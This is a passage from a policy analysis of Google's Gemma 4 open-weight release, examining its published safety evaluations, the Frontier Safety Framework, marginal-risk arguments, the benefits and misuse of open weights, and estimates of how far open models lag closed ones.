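| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 110 | 2150 |
| Difficult tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4% | 36% |

These benchmarks don't measure the ability to cause harm, but they do test scientific knowledge and programming skill, which weapons and cyber tests also draw on. An improvement this large is therefore a good reason to repeat those tests and publish the results.

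The report contains no such results. It covers content policies on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, and Google says models of every size produced "minimal policy violations". Google commits to upholding the Frontier Safety Framework in a single sentence. It also gives no results for versions that testers fine-tuned to remove refusals.

Google tested the Gemma 4 models without safety filters, which makes sense because an attacker wouldn't use them. However, the models still had their refusal training, so the tests show how they behave before anyone tampers with them. These results matter for ordinary users but provide little evidence about severe misuse.

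Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes the evaluations as equal in rigour to those for Gemini, but again lists only content-policy categories. The product page, *Gemma 4*, mentions the same "infrastructure security protocols" that the company uses for its proprietary models. These can protect the weights from tampering before release, but they don't limit what a user can do with a downloaded copy.

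Under the strategy, a model's safety case depends more on capability tests when Google keeps less control over the model. Yet Google published fewer of these tests for Gemma 4 than for the much weaker Gemma 2.

Google may have good evidence that it hasn't published. It could also argue that Gemma 4 is weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, which did not reach any critical capability level (CCL), so Gemma 4 can't have reached one either. That argument would be reasonable if Gemma 4 is weaker at every relevant skill and Google tested Gemini 3 Pro as thoroughly as an attacker with its weights could. But Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and an alert threshold that leaves enough time to build safeguards for a closed model may be too high for an open one.

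Direct tests would settle the matter better, and OpenAI showed they are feasible by reporting results for adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had done this, so Google's practice is normal for the industry.

The licence has also become more permissive. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the models commercially. The licence itself contains no list of prohibited uses like the one for the first Gemma models. In Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*, Google's Farabet and Lacombe say that developers had asked for fewer restrictions. The change probably makes little difference to severe misuse, since licence terms would be unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

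### What the Framework allows

Version 3.1 of the Framework does not rule out publishing the weights of a model that has reached a CCL. Google may depart from the recommended level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

This exception applies only to security, and Google would still need a safety case. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model. Google could hardly base the safety case on those safeguards, so it would have to rely on the other considerations the Framework allows, above all what comparable public models can already do.

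The Framework contains no separate alert threshold for open-weight models and doesn't require tests on versions with the refusals removed. For models behind the frontier, such as Gemma, Google may first use general benchmarks and other characteristics to decide whether a full capability assessment is necessary. This screening saves work on small models that are clearly harmless, but it is less suitable for an open model whose scores have at least doubled, because Google can't undo the release.

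### When a release adds little risk

In 2024, Google's main argument for releasing Gemma was that people already had access to larger and more capable systems. Google expected both the first and second generations of Gemma to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk. This argument is about how much more harm people could do because of the release, which may be almost nothing even if the model itself is dangerous.

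This comparison with existing models is the right way to decide whether to release a single model. If an attacker has a 4% chance of success with the best model already available and the same chance with the new one, withholding the new one does not make anyone safer.

The comparison supports Google fairly well for Gemma 4. On June 19, 2026, seven open models from other developers ranked above Gemma 4 31B on Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. But most of those models are much harder to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A compressed version of Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes and runs on a consumer graphics card. Attackers who want to work offline at home might therefore gain something from Gemma that they couldn't get from the larger models.

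But other small models are about as good. The Decoder reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond in a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, while Qwen3.5 27B, an open model of similar size, scored 85.8%. Unless Gemma is much better at something specifically dangerous, an attacker could use Qwen instead. Checking whether it is requires capability tests on both models, so the added-risk argument doesn't remove the need for testing.

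The argument that a release adds little risk also works better for developers that match existing models than for those that surpass them. Suppose the best public model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success, and a developer releases one that raises this to 2.5%. The next developer raises it to 3%. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after twelve such releases the chance is 8%. A release contributes to this rise only if the model is more capable than the existing ones.

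### Who benefits from open weights

Much research on safeguards depends on open models, because outside researchers can study their internal activations, change their weights and repeat each other's experiments. They can do none of this with an ordinary Gemini account. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested their unlearning method on a Gemma model, and Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

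Open weights also spread power more widely. Google argued in 2024 that Gemma would lower the economic and technical barriers for new companies and independent developers. A business with its own copy doesn't depend on Google's prices, rules or continued interest in the product. By August 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (IT之家, 2026).

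Open weights also help defenders, especially those whom vetting leaves out. A rural clinic without a security team can't easily qualify for the Fairwind Program, but it can download Gemma without approval and run it on its own machines, which keeps patient data on site. A security researcher who keeps getting wrongful refusals can fine-tune the model to remove them. Gemma is much less capable than Argon, but these users can get it immediately, and nobody can revoke their access.

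The same freedom makes open models attractive for abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is a terrible harm, though not the kind of mass catastrophe the 2025 paper is about. It does show that malicious users will modify open models and share them, and that developers can't recall the models once that happens.

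Google wrote in 2024 that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since Google can't see what people do with private copies, and someone who used one for a crime would have no reason to report it.

For models well below a CCL, the benefits of openness make a strong case for releasing the weights. The case weakens quickly as a model approaches a CCL, because the benefits grow gradually with capability while the worst possible outcome becomes much worse. If a new model's weights were withheld, researchers and small companies could still use the previous generation, and vetted access to the new model could provide some of what they would lose. But they would still depend on the developer for that access, and independence is the benefit supporters of decentralisation care about most.

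### If another company releases a similar model

Google controls only its own models' weights. As Shah and colleagues concede, an attacker who meets strong safeguards on one system can switch to a less protected one. How much this undermines the restrictions on Gemini depends on how far the alternatives lag behind it in capability.

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about four months. Their figure covers the first five months of the year, according to Kili Technology, a data company. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of six to twelve months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

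On Arena, the difference is barely noticeable. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 1508 in June, against 1475 for the best open one, GLM 5.1. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the closed model's answer only about 55% of the time. But writing an answer that people like is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a web browser, so the lag on cyber tasks is the better guide to misuse.

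If Argon was at the frontier when Google announced it on September 30, 2026, and these lags hold, open models with similar cyber skills will appear between the end of January and the end of April 2027. Their safeguards may be as easy to defeat as those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Even so, restricting Gemini buys time. At the rate used earlier to illustrate patching, about 59% of systems would be protected after four months and 79% after seven, compared with 11% after two weeks. The value of the delay depends on how long society needs to adapt. If L is the lag and D is the time from the first dangerous model until adequate defences are in place, perfect safeguards on every closed model would remove this share of the dangerous period:

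share = L / D

If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, that lag covers a third of the time defenders need when defences take a year to build, but only about 7% when they take five years. Restricting only closed models therefore helps more against cyber attacks, where defenders can respond fairly quickly, than against biological weapons, where they need much longer. This poses a difficulty for Google's strategy, because the reason to rely on safeguards in biology is also that defences there take so long.

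Restrictions could also lengthen the lag, since Google's defences against distillation make it harder for competitors to catch up. If Google published Argon's weights, the lag behind Argon would be zero. Not every attacker will switch to an open model. Running a large one requires expensive hardware or a hosting company, which may do some monitoring of its own. An amateur may also use the chatbot they already know.

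Capability tests are useful even where safeguards on Gemini achieve little, because a dangerous result in a closed model is an early sign that open models may soon have the same ability. Governments could use the time before then to prepare, and other developers could test their next model more carefully before publishing its weights. For this to work, Google would have to disclose enough about Argon's results for outsiders to judge how close Argon is to a CCL, which they can't do from the phrase "cannot rule out".
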